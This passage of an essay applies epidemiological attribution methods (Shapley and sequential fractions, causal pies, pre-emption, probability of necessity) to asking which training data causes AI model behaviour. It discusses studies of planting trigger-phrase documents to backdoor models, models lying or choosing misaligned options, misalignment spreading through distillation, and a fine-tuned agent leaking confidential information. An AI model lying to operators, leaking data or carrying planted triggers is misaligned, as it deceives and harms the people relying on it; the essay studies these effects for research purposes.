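Krieger also criticises researchers who treat the share of variation a factor explains as the share of cases it causes. In 2015, Tomasetti and Vogelstein reported that cancer is more common in tissues whose stem cells divide more often. The number of divisions explained 65% of the variation in cancer risk between tissues, and they concluded that only a third of that variation was due to the environment or inherited traits. Many people took this to mean that two-thirds of cancers were bad luck. Weinberg and Zaykin replied by imagining a new carcinogen that doubles the incidence of every cancer. It would cause half of all cases, but the 65% wouldn't change, because the risk in every tissue would rise by the same factor.

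Comparisons between AI models can miss a cause in the same way. If twenty models all learned from the same collection of web pages, those pages can't explain why some of the models lie more than others. But without those pages, the models might not lie at all.

The fractions for different causes can total more than 100%, but Krieger is wrong to say that they must. They total 80% when sources A and B are independent and zero when they are substitutes. They can also total exactly 100%, but that doesn't show that the causes are separate or that the list is complete.

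### Removing sources one after another

In 1995, Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced a way to divide up the joint effect. Their sequential attributable fraction measures how much more disease would disappear if one exposure were removed after certain others. The sequential fractions add up to the joint fraction in any order of removal, because each counts only the reduction beyond what the earlier removals achieved.

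Benichou illustrates this with a French study of 200 people with cancer of the oesophagus and 775 people without it. In unadjusted figures, heavier drinking (at least 40 grams of alcohol a day) accounted for 70.9% of cases, heavier smoking (at least 10 grams of tobacco a day) for 32.4%, and the two together for 86.2%. If drinking is counted first, smoking's sequential fraction is 86.2% − 70.9%, or 15.3%. If smoking is counted first, its fraction is 32.4% and drinking's is 53.8%. A health department planning to tackle drinking first would therefore use the 15.3% figure for smoking.

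When exposures have no natural order, one can use Eide and Gefeller's average attributable fraction, which is the mean of an exposure's sequential fractions over every possible order. In the French study, this average is 62.4% for drinking and 23.9% for smoking, which again add up to about 86.2%.

For K sources in a corpus, let v(S) be the share of harm that removing a set of sources S would prevent. The average fraction for source k is

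Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [v(S and k) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of sources that doesn't include k, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all removal orders in which exactly the sources in S are removed before k. There are |S|! ways to arrange the sources before k, (K − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and K! orders in total. The second bracket is k's sequential fraction after the sources in S have been removed. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, use this form to save computation, because it avoids recalculating the same quantity for different orders.

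The formula is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperating group. The usual definition adds contributors one at a time instead of removing them, but the result is the same. If A is removed first, then B, then C, the drop from removing B is the difference between having B and C and having only C. If the sources are added in reverse order, adding B produces a rise of the same size. Each removal order matches one addition order in this way, so the two averages are equal.

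With partners, A's sequential fraction is 80% if it goes first and 0% if it goes second. With substitutes, the two figures are reversed. The average is 40% in both cases, or 20 of the 50 percentage points. B's average is the same, and so are both sources' averages when they are independent. This is because the Shapley value gives interchangeable contributors equal shares, and all the shares add up to the joint effect.

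A developer would most want to know whether removing one source would prevent most of the harm or none of it, but a report that attributes 20 points to each source does not show this. Reporting the interaction as well would distinguish the cases. The interaction is the rate with both sources, minus the rate with A alone, minus the rate with B alone, plus the rate with neither. It is 40 points for partners, zero for independent sources and −40 for substitutes.

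Shapley shares also depend on how the corpus is divided into sources. Suppose source A in the substitutes case is two websites, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Listing the websites separately gives three substitutes with equal shares, so B's share falls from 20 points to 13.3, even though B, the model and its behaviour haven't changed. If the shares determined how much compensation each owner paid, B's owner could pay less just because A's websites were listed separately.

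A Shapley share also isn't the proportion of cases that an exposure caused. Fuchs and Berger (2004) raise this objection to both ordinary and average attributable fractions in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*. When A and B are substitutes, an average fraction of 40% for A doesn't mean that A contributed to 40% of the harmful outputs. A may have contributed to more of them, or B may have pre-empted A in most of them.

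Removing one exposure can also change another. A better diet can lower blood pressure, so improving everyone's diet leaves less high blood pressure to remove. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, warn that the usual calculations ignore this and can give biased results. Their alternative specifies which risk factors affect which others. The same issue arises when a model generates some of its own later training data, as in reinforcement learning. Taking the robot stories out of pretraining would change the answers the model tries during reinforcement learning, and so which ones the developer can reward. Researchers who reuse the original model's answers to train the comparison model will miss that part of the stories' effect.

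### Causal pie weights

Another approach gives shares to the pies themselves. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, calculate a weight for each class of sufficient cause. With two exposures, there are four classes, depending on whether a pie contains neither exposure, only A, only B or both. Write r₀ for the rate with neither exposure, r_A and r_B for the rates with one, and r_AB for the rate with both. In a population where everyone has both exposures, the weights are

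neither: r₀ / r_AB

only A: (r_A − r₀) / r_AB

only B: (r_B − r₀) / r_AB

both: (r_AB − r_A − r_B + r₀) / r_AB

The weights always total 100%. In Rothman and Greenland's example, they are 8% for neither habit, 25% for smoking alone, 17% for drinking alone and 50% for the two together. Smoking's attributable fraction is 75%, the sum of its own weight and the joint weight.

Lee and Wu applied a more general version to deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, some of whom smoke, chew betel quid (a preparation of areca nut) or do both. They attributed 19.7% of deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to betel quid alone, 27.1% to the combination and 34.7% to neither. If no one had chewed betel quid, 45.6% of the deaths would have been prevented, more than the 18.5% attributed to betel quid alone. A health authority can learn more from these weights than from a Shapley value, because the weights keep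 the joint cases separate.

For partners A and B, the weights are 20% for neither source and 80% for both together, which describes the case correctly. For substitutes, the weights are 20% for neither, 80% for A alone, 80% for B alone and −80% for both together. These also total 100%, but a class of causes can't have produced a negative share of the harm, so at least one of the method's assumptions must be false.

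Lee and Wu list four assumptions and say that all of them are hard to check:

- The absence of an exposure never helps to cause the disease.
- Each class of pie is completed at the same rate in everyone who has the relevant exposures.
- In a short enough interval, no more than one class of pie is completed in any one person.
- The exposures and rates stay constant over the study period.

The third assumption fails when the sources are substitutes. It is plausible for many diseases, since two independent processes rarely finish at the same instant. But when a model answers a prompt, either source may be enough to produce the same harmful answer, and there is no waiting period in which one source's pie could be completed before the other's. The first assumption is also doubtful for training data, because the absence of good examples seems to have been one of the causes of misaligned choices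 in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

Even if we know every rate exactly, we may not be able to identify the sufficient causes, or pies. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General Theory for Interactions in Sufficient Cause Models with Dichotomous Exposures*, show that different sets of sufficient causes can often explain the same outcomes. To adapt one of their examples, suppose that researchers train models on all eight combinations of three data sources, A, B and C, and give each model the same prompt. A model lies if its corpus contains exactly one of B and C, with or without A. If the corpus contains both B and C, the model lies only if A is there too. The lie from the model trained on all three sources could be due to A acting with B or to A acting with C, and both explanations fit all eight results.

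### Single documents and groups of documents

Splitting a corpus into documents instead of sources makes overlap between causes much more common, because web data contains many documents that say nearly the same thing. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed Data Shapley in 2019 to value individual training examples. It scores each example by how much adding it improves a model's performance, averaged over every order in which the examples could be added. The same calculation could use the rate of harmful outputs instead of performance. If two identical documents are each enough to teach a behaviour, leave-one-out retraining gives both a score of zero, while Data Shapley gives each half of the effect.

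Calculating Shapley values exactly would require training a model on every possible subset of the corpus. Ghorbani and Zou instead sampled random orders of the examples and stopped adding examples once the model's performance had nearly levelled off. Even this requires far too much training to use directly on a large language model. Jiachen Wang and colleagues later avoided retraining by calculating Shapley values for the examples in each small batch during a single training run and adding them up. This measures contributions to that run, but it doesn't estimate what a model trained on a different corpus would have done.

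Data Shapley's average also includes comparisons of little relevance to the model in question. A document is equally likely to come at any position in a random order, so a tenth of the comparisons add it to a corpus less than a tenth of the full size. Training on a corpus that small might produce a model too weak to generate coherent false statements.

People often estimate the effect of a group of documents by adding up its members' scores. In 2019, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues compared such sums, calculated with influence functions, to the results of retraining without the group. The sums ranked groups by their effect fairly well but tended to underestimate its size. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the influence of a group of related examples is generally at least the sum of its members' individual influences, and later studies found that it can be much larger. One of those studies, by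 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues in 2020, added terms to the influence function for interactions between a group's members.

We would expect this tendency if similar documents are substitutes, but it doesn't always hold. When A and B are partners, their separate effects are 40 points each, which add up to twice the joint effect.

### How many documents are enough

A 2025 experiment showed how much the number of similar documents can matter. Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by meaningless text, to test whether the models would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase. Planting 100 documents didn't reliably produce this behaviour, but planting 250 did at every model size. The largest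 models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the planted documents were a much smaller share of their training data, about 0.00016% of the tokens.

For this behaviour, the number of documents was a better measure of dose than their share of the corpus, so the tiny share is weak evidence that documents are harmless. But the trigger phrase hardly occurs in ordinary text, so nothing else in the corpus taught the model to respond to it differently. Honest and dishonest characters both appear throughout ordinary writing, so the effect of robot stories on lying may well depend on their share of the corpus.

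A simplified version of the experiment shows how a threshold affects a single document's attributable fraction. Suppose a model has the behaviour if and only if its corpus contains at least 250 planted documents. If the corpus contains 500, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each planted document has an attributable fraction of zero. If it contains exactly 250, removing any one prevents all the harm, so each has a fraction of 100% and the total is 25,000%. The two models behave identically, and in both cases removing all the planted documents would prevent all the harm.

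The Shapley value divides the harm equally, giving each document 1/500 or 1/250 of it. If 500 documents are added in random order, the behaviour appears when the 250th arrives, and each document has a 1 in 500 chance of being the 250th. The shares are never zero and never total more than 100%. However, they don't show that the developer would have to find and remove at least 251 of the 500 documents to stop the behaviour.

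Real thresholds are less sharp, but the wrong answers that Li and colleagues planted in Qwen3-8B followed a similar pattern. They hardly changed until well over a quarter of the planted examples had been removed. (The examples to remove were selected using different attribution methods, so the number removed may not be the only reason.) Someone who removed the planted examples a few at a time would have seen little effect from each early removal, although together these removals brought the model closer to the point where the behaviour collapsed.

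This also means that a developer can't judge a filter only by the share of harmful text it removes. Under the simplified threshold, a filter that removes 90% of 500 planted documents leaves 50 and prevents all the harm. With 5,000 planted documents, the same filter leaves 500 and prevents none of the harm.

### When to divide the blame

Dividing an effect among sources is most useful when people have a fixed total to distribute. For example, a company might want to split a payment among the publishers whose text improved its model. *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention* (Eide, 2008) lists apportioning legal responsibility among the uses of attributable fractions. The Shapley value distributes the whole total and gives interchangeable contributors equal shares, which many people would consider fair. But choosing it is a decision about fairness,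 and other rules could divide the same effect differently.

Shapley values can also help researchers find large groups of near-duplicates, which leave-one-out scores miss. Researchers can then remove a whole group and retrain.

The right comparison depends on the decision being made about the data. If a publisher asks a developer to withdraw its articles, the relevant fraction is the one for removing only those articles. A developer that has already filtered out forums and is considering removing fiction too needs the sequential fraction for fiction. Frakt, Jha and Glied (2020), in *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions*, reach a similar conclusion about public health. They argue that dividing health into factors that total 100% doesn't help guide policy, and that researchers should evaluate interventions instead.

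A developer can only tell whether a kind of text is responsible for a behaviour by removing it together with any likely substitutes. If removing stories about treacherous robots leaves the rate of lying unchanged, that may be because safety papers and news articles describe the same behaviour. To find out, the developer could train models on all four combinations: both groups of text, only the stories, only the papers and articles, and neither.

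Tice and colleagues reported a cost of $35,000 per model, so those four models would cost $140,000, not counting any repeats to allow for chance. Calculating exact Shapley values for ten sources would require a model for each of 1,024 combinations, which would cost about $36 million. Epidemiologists can estimate the results for most such combinations from a statistical model fitted to one set of patients, but an AI developer has to train a new model for each combination or rely on an approximation. Measuring the joint effect of all ten sources would take only two models, one trained with them and one without.

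## When another cause would have produced the same behaviour

Suppose a developer removes a group of documents, trains a new model, and finds that it behaves just as badly as the old one. The attributable fraction is then zero, whether the documents had nothing to do with the behaviour or they caused it in the first model and something else caused it in the second.

### Cases caused and cases brought forward

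Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, pointed out that epidemiologists were using one name for several different quantities. They divided the exposed people who fall ill during a study into three groups:

- A₀ people whom the exposure did not affect, who would have fallen ill at the same time without it.
- A₁ people whose illness the exposure brought forward, who would have fallen ill without it, but later in the study.
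- A₂ people who would not have fallen ill by the end of the study without the exposure.

If the exposure never prevents illness, then

excess fraction = A₂ / (A₀ + A₁ + A₂)

etiologic fraction = (A₁ + A₂) / (A₀ + A₁ + A₂)

The excess fraction is another name for the attributable fraction. The etiologic fraction is never smaller, and it can be much larger.

Their main example is a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapon test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, none in the first five years and six in the last five. Without the radiation, 18 would have developed it in that time.

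Two biological explanations fit these numbers. In the first, radiation makes every case occur five years early. Without radiation, the six cases in the last five years would have occurred after the study ended, and the other 18 would still have occurred during it. In the second, radiation causes mutations in six people who would otherwise have stayed healthy, and plays no part in the other 18 cases.

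| | Every case comes five years early | Six new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected (A₀) | 0 | 18 |
| Brought forward within the study (A₁) | 18 | 0 |
| Would not have occurred in the period (A₂) | 6 | 6 |
| Excess fraction | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Etiologic fraction | 1.0 | 0.25 |

A perfect comparison group, identical except for the radiation, would have 18 cases under both accounts, which gives an excess fraction of (24 − 18)/24, or 0.25. But the 18 is the sum of A₀ and A₁, and the comparison can't show how many cases belong to each. Studying far more soldiers would only make the total more precise. To choose between 0.25 and 1.0, researchers would need to know how radiation leads to leukaemia.

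Recording when people fall ill doesn't solve the problem either. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, imagine 100 people with a certain gene variant and 100 counterparts who are identical except that they lack it. After 12 years, five people with the variant have liver cancer, compared with three of their counterparts, so the excess fraction is 2/5, or 40%. But one of the five got cancer because of the variant and would later have got it anyway from a combination of causes that included hepatitis C and alcohol. The variant therefore helped to cause three of the five cases, and the etiologic fraction is 60%. Dividing the number of cases by the years of follow-up, a common way to allow for timing, gives the same ratio between the groups, about 1.7, as counting cases. To find the extra case, researchers would have to compare each person with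 their counterpart at the moment of diagnosis.

The excess share of the rate can differ from both the etiologic fraction and the excess fraction. In another example from Greenland and Robins, an exposure halves everyone's remaining life, so it contributes to every death and the etiologic fraction is 100%. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the exposure doubles the death rate, so the excess share of the rate is 50%. After a period equal to the average lifetime without the exposure, 86% of the exposed (1 − e⁻²) have died, compared with the 63% (1 − e⁻¹) who would have died without it, so the excess fraction at that point is 27%.

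The excess fraction also depends on when the study ends. Before modern life support, rabies killed everyone who developed its symptoms, so it helped to cause all their deaths. But 120 years after infection, they would all have been dead even without rabies, so the excess fraction by then is zero.

In a more extreme case, a machine-gun bullet instantly kills a soldier at the battle of the Somme, ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, even though the shell would have killed him if the gunner had missed. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect before a second sufficient cause can. Without the bullet, the same number of men would have been alive at the end of the day, so he is not an excess case. If the bullet and the shell had killed him at the same instant, philosophers would call it over-determination.

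### Training steps instead of years

Greenland and Robins wrote about disease, but the amount of training can play a role similar to that of time. This is only an analogy, and they did not propose it.

Suppose a corpus includes a manual on picking locks and thousands of forum posts that together contain the same information. With the manual, the model learns every technique 100 billion tokens earlier than it would from the posts alone. At several points in training, the developer asks the model 100 questions about picking locks.

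| Tokens so far | Correct answers with the manual | Correct answers without it | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 200 billion | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| 300 billion | 70 | 50 | 29% |
| 400 billion | 80 | 70 | 13% |
| 500 billion | 80 | 80 | 0% |

Tests of the two finished models would show no effect, even though the manual made the model learn everything it knows about locks earlier. For most purposes only the finished model matters, because nobody uses the version from 200 billion tokens. Greenland and Robins take a similar view of whether a drug used in labour causes deaths during delivery. The relevant outcome is whether a death has occurred by the end of the delivery, so the excess fraction is the right measure.

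Model size can replace time in the analogy. A document might enable a model with 7 billion parameters to do something that only a model with 70 billion could learn from other text. The document's attributable fraction is then zero among large models and 100% among small ones. Small models run on ordinary computers, so the document could still matter a great deal for misuse.

In such cases a developer learns more from the length of the delay than from either fraction. Greenland and Robins likewise suggest measuring years of life lost. The etiologic fraction for death is close to 100% for both Tay–Sachs disease and Huntington's disease, but Tay–Sachs kills in early childhood, while people with Huntington's usually live well into adulthood.

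Developers can measure delays more directly than epidemiologists can. They save copies of a model during training, and can put the same questions to those copies and to copies of a second model trained without the manual. This is close to comparing each patient with an identical counterpart at the moment of diagnosis. But chance also affects when a model learns something, so developers would need several training runs of each kind. Models can also lose a behaviour later in training, which has no equivalent in the leukaemia example.

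Pre-emption can happen within a single training run. The better the model already predicts a document, the less that document changes the weights. If the manual comes first, the model can already predict much of what the forum posts say about locks, so the posts have little effect. Without the manual, the same posts would cause larger updates, and the model would learn the same techniques from them. TracIn, which adds up the effects of individual updates, would give the manual a high score, while leave-one-out retraining would give it a score near zero. Both results would be correct, because TracIn describes how this model learned the techniques, and retraining shows whether a model trained without the manual would have learned them too.

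Researchers who study the internal parts of trained networks have the same difficulty. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes backup components that take over when researchers switch off the ones that normally do a task. Testing components one at a time misses the backups. Mueller adds that when several components have the same effect, their effects usually add up, so switching one off still makes a measurable difference. If the same is true of training documents, complete pre-emption may be less common than partial pre-emption, in which removing a document has some effect, but a smaller one than the document had in the original run.

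### Four competing causes

After text is deleted from the training data, the remaining data may contain similar information. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by pretraining models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They looked for 50-token passages that a model had memorised, meaning that, given the first half, it could produce the second half exactly. They found about 152,000 such passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and retrained from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages.

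For every surviving passage they looked up, the researchers found near-duplicates that the filter had missed. A stricter filter removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorised passage. A model retrained on the remaining text completed only about 1% of the passages, many of them predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

The researchers chose only passages that the original model had completed, so the attributable fraction is about 60% when D includes only exact copies and 99% when it includes everything similar. Both figures are probably a little too high, because a second model trained on the full corpus would also have failed on some passages by chance.

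A model may also infer the missing content from scattered facts. For example, a filter might remove every document that describes a dangerous procedure from beginning to end, but leave separate papers that each explain one step. Ken Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that models can combine fragments. They made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each of several short texts that were too recent for the models to have seen. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a text exactly after fine-tuning on versions in which random tokens had replaced about half of the original ones. But when each version contained only a 25-token piece of the text surrounded by random tokens, most models failed. The experiment also doesn't show how often a model could work out a procedure that nobody has written down, which is harder than reconstructing wording.

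Later training can produce a behaviour almost regardless of the pretraining corpus. In the synthetic world of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, for example, misbehaviour on the easiest task spread to other settings at a rate of 15% to 18% after fine-tuning, whether misaligned examples had made up a third of the pretraining data or all of it. On the hardest task, however, the rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned examples increased from a third to all.

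The fourth competing cause is material in the prompt, such as the search results that let the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* use information they had never learned. Unlike the other three, it can change from one conversation to the next.

A retraining experiment needs a separate check for each other possible cause. Searching the remaining corpus for close copies shows whether similar information is still there. Testing the model on the separate facts shows whether it knows what it would need to infer the rest. Testing before and after post-training shows what the later stages contribute, and testing with and without search shows what retrieved text in the prompt contributes.

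### What epidemiologists assume about competing risks

Epidemiologists often calculate how much longer people would live if nobody died of a particular disease. They commonly use a cause-deleted life table, which sets the death rate from one cause to zero and leaves the other rates unchanged. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, which applies this method to ten Latin American countries, calls the result a counterfactual exercise, not a forecast.

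The other causes of death are competing risks, because someone who dies of one disease can't later die of another. Keeping their rates constant assumes that they are independent of the cause removed. According to *Competing risks to breast cancer mortality in Catalonia*, this may be wrong, because weight, smoking and diet affect both breast cancer and heart disease. People who avoid a death from breast cancer may therefore have an unusual risk of dying from something else.

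As with obesity, the answer also depends on how we imagine removing the cause. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) discusses a lifelong heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. If he had never smoked, he would have avoided the cancer and also had a lower risk of heart disease, so he might have lived much longer. If chemotherapy had cured the cancer instead, his other risks would have stayed high.

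Statisticians distinguish two effects that a treatment can have when competing events exist. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) defines a total effect, which includes any effect the treatment has through the competing events, and a direct effect, which does not. *Estimating causal effects in the presence of competing events using regression standardisation* explains that researchers who estimate the direct effect by imagining that nobody dies of other causes need data on whatever affects both deaths from the cause being studied and deaths from other causes.

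A developer must similarly choose between two comparisons. Removing the robot stories while leaving post-training, search and everything else as usual shows the stories' total effect on what users experience. Also blocking the other causes, for instance by testing base models without search, shows what the stories can do alone. The stories can have a large effect alone even when their total effect is close to zero.

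For a model, the independence assumption is about prompts. Suppose the robot stories are enough to make a model lie on 40% of prompts, and other text is enough on 50%. If the two sets of prompts are independent, they overlap on 20% of all prompts, and the model lies on 70%. Without the stories, the model would still lie on 50%, so the attributable fraction is 20/70, or 29%. The etiologic fraction could be anything from 29% to 57% (40/70), depending on which source produced the lies on the prompts where either was enough.

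If the sets don't overlap, the model lies on 90% of prompts and removing the stories prevents 44% of the lies. If every prompt in the smaller set is also in the larger one, removing the stories prevents none. The sets seem likely to overlap a lot, because a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie probably strengthens the effect of both sources. Gatto and Campbell show how much a shared condition can increase overlap. Two causes that require three separate conditions between them, each present in 40% of people, coincide in 6.4% of people. If the causes share a condition, so that only two are required, they coincide in 16%.

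Removing D can also make the other causes stronger. If the developer keeps the number of tokens fixed, the model trains on the remaining text more often, including any text that teaches the same behaviour.

Even the rates for every combination of causes may not reveal an overlap. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes a group of two people. In one version, either exposure is enough to make the first person ill, while the second falls ill only with both. In another, each exposure makes a different person ill. In both versions, half the group falls ill with either exposure alone, and everyone does with both.

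AI researchers could tell these versions apart by training models on every combination of sources and giving them the same prompts. Studies of people can't do this, because each person has only one set of exposures. If two models, each trained on only one of the sources, both lie on a certain prompt, then either source is enough to cause the lie. The researchers still wouldn't know which source produced the lie in the model trained on both.

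### Removing the culprit from fine-tuning data

In two recent experiments, researchers removed the most obviously harmful content from fine-tuning data, and the models behaved almost as badly without it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* describes one of these experiments, which used distillation, where one model (the student) is trained on signals from another (the teacher). The researchers made the teacher by fine-tuning an assistant on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. The student was an unaltered copy of the same assistant.

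In the version called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers to harmless prompts. The teacher only scores each token, based on how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Training then raises the probability of tokens that score well. The student became misaligned even though it never trained on anything the teacher had written.

One possible explanation was that the student occasionally wrote a harmful answer, the teacher scored it highly, and training made such answers more common. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every answer and discard the misaligned or incoherent ones before they could affect the student. This left 80% to 85% of the answers. After three passes through the prompts, the students gave misaligned answers at these rates:

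| Student | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 33.8% | 34.4% |

The fraction attributable to the discarded answers is between about −2% and 2%. The teacher was still misaligned, and its scores on harmless answers seem to have been enough to change the student. The discarded answers may have had some effect in the unfiltered runs, but if so, the scores on the other answers made up for removing them.

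A further test supports this explanation. The researchers used scores from a teacher trained on bad medical tutoring, but took the answers from a different model, which they had trained to write bad sports summaries. The student gave misaligned answers 52% of the time, close to the 53% when the tutoring model supplied both the scores and the answers. When the sports model supplied the scores and the tutoring model supplied the answers, the rate was only 13%.

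The text still influenced how much misalignment the student acquired. In a separate comparison, a Llama student's misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 67.2% when the prompts were varied everyday requests, but only to 24.5% when they were mathematics problems. A developer could therefore reduce the misalignment by changing the prompts, even though removing harmful answers did not reduce it.

In the other experiment, described in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an AI agent using software tools. In some records, the agent does something harmful along the way. For example, an agent assigned to analyse students' work slows down an unrelated program on the same computer. Dixit then tested how often the model leaked confidential information in an unrelated scenario from Anthropic.

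The results for different training data provide several possible references:

| Fine-tuning data | Rate of leaking | Attributable fraction with this as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% | |
| The same records with harmful actions removed | 24.6% | 1% |
| Similar records, harmless from the start | 15.5% | 38% |
| ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% | 71% |
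| No fine-tuning | 4.6% | 82% |

Only 1% of the leaking is attributable to the harmful actions when the rest of each record stays in place. Dixit concludes that asking a model to write about a misbehaving agent affects the whole record, so deleting the worst steps leaves much of the influence behind. The gap between 24.6% and 15.5% supports this, since neither set of records contained harmful actions. The experiment doesn't identify what the remaining influence consists of. The tool names looked ordinary, but the order of the steps may contribute. The model that writes the records also matters. Harmless records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to a leaking rate of 11.0%, compared with 15.5% for those from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

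Dixit tested one model, and the main results come from a single version of each scenario. With 1,000 responses per model, random variation between responses can't easily explain the larger gaps, but a differently worded scenario might produce different rates.

Both experiments tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining. A small amount of further training changed how finished assistants tended to behave. The results give no reason to doubt that removing documents from pretraining can keep a model from acquiring knowledge, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*. But they do show that after a developer removes harmful passages, the source of those passages may still influence the model in other ways.

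### When toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify

Later training can reverse a document's effect as well as mask it, as happened with the documents about misaligned AI in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal with toxic language. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic and used an automated tool to score its responses from 0 (harmless) to 100.

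These are the average scores on one set of prompts:

| Method of detoxification | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while the model generates text.

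Without detoxification, the 4chan text raised the toxicity score by 8.1 points, or 16% of the higher score. After DPO, the model trained on that text scored 11.4 points lower than the clean model, so the attributable fraction would be negative. A developer who tested only the base models would remove the forum posts and end up with a more toxic assistant after DPO.

Kenneth Li and colleagues suggest that a model has to encounter enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other concepts, and that later training or steering can then suppress it without disturbing much else. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan posts than from that of a model trained without them. Strong steering made the model trained with 4chan posts noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. But weak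 steering left that model less toxic than strong steering left the other one, and did less damage to its predictions.

With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan supplied 10% of the text. Larger amounts raised it again, though not to the level of the clean model. The researchers trained each mixture twice, and the models were small, so the best proportion for a large model could be quite different. They also kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with 4chan posts trained on more text overall. Training another model with the same amount of extra text, but from ordinary sources, would show whether the extra training contributed to the result.

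## From a rate to blame for one output

Suppose a model tells its operator a lie that costs the operator money. The operator wants to know whether the stories in the training data about treacherous robots caused that particular lie. An attributable fraction doesn't answer this directly, because it describes a rate over many outputs.

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, suggests why many epidemiologists resist going from a rate to a single case. If 60% of the balls in a box are blue, and someone draws one and hides it behind a screen, that ball is either blue or not. Calling it "60% likely to be blue" relies on a different idea of probability. A cause is harder to establish than the ball's colour, because removing the screen would show the colour, but rereading the lie can't show whether the model would have told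 it without the stories.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN), which fits the operator's question. PN is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, models trained with ordinary text about AI in the corpus chose the misaligned option on 45% of questions, and models trained without it did so on 31%. If one model of each kind answered the same 100 questions once, totals of 45 and 31 wouldn't show how many questions got a misaligned answer from both models, and the probability of necessity (PN) depends on that number.

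| | The text never prevents a bad answer | The two models' answers are independent | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer from both models | 31 | 14 | 0 |
| Bad answer only with the text | 14 | 31 | 45 |
| Bad answer only without the text | 0 | 17 | 31 |
| Bad answer from neither | 55 | 38 | 24 |
| Probability of necessity | 31% | 69% | 100% |

In the third row, the text prevents a bad answer that the model would otherwise have given. Each such case cancels out a case in the second row when someone compares the totals. If c is the share of questions on which the text prevents a bad answer, then

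PN = (R1 − R0 + c) / R1

This equals the attributable fraction only if c is zero. When nobody knows c, Tian and Pearl's bounds apply:

max(0, R1 − R0) / R1 ≤ PN ≤ min(R1, 1 − R0) / R1

With rates of 45% and 31%, the lower bound is 14/45, or 31%. The upper bound is 100%, because the 45 questions on which one model behaved badly could all be among the 69 on which the model without the text behaved well. The rates alone can't narrow this range.

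The bounds require one assumption, exogeneity, which means that nothing else links the exposure to the outcome. A training experiment comes close to meeting it, because the researchers choose each model's corpus. The single figure of 31% also requires monotonicity, or "no prevention", which means that the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone. This is plausible for smoking and lung cancer but much less so for training data, because changing the corpus changes the weights behind every answer, and some answers are likely to improve while others get worse. The 31% is therefore best read as a minimum.

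In *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation*, Tian and Wu (2024) consider a different assumption, that a case's outcome with the exposure is independent of its outcome without it. With no other information about the questions, this assumption gives the 69% in the table. But a question that makes one model more likely to give a harmful answer probably does the same to the other, so the true figure is likely below 69%.

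The range disappears if the outcome never occurs without the exposure, because R0 is then zero and both bounds are 100%. Lawyers call such a disease a signature disease, and asbestosis is the usual example. The legal blog Tortini (2026) points out that doctors can still mistake other scarring of the lungs for asbestosis. A model's response to a planted trigger phrase is a similar case if nothing else in the corpus could have taught the model that response. Lying is not a similar case, because it can have many possible causes.

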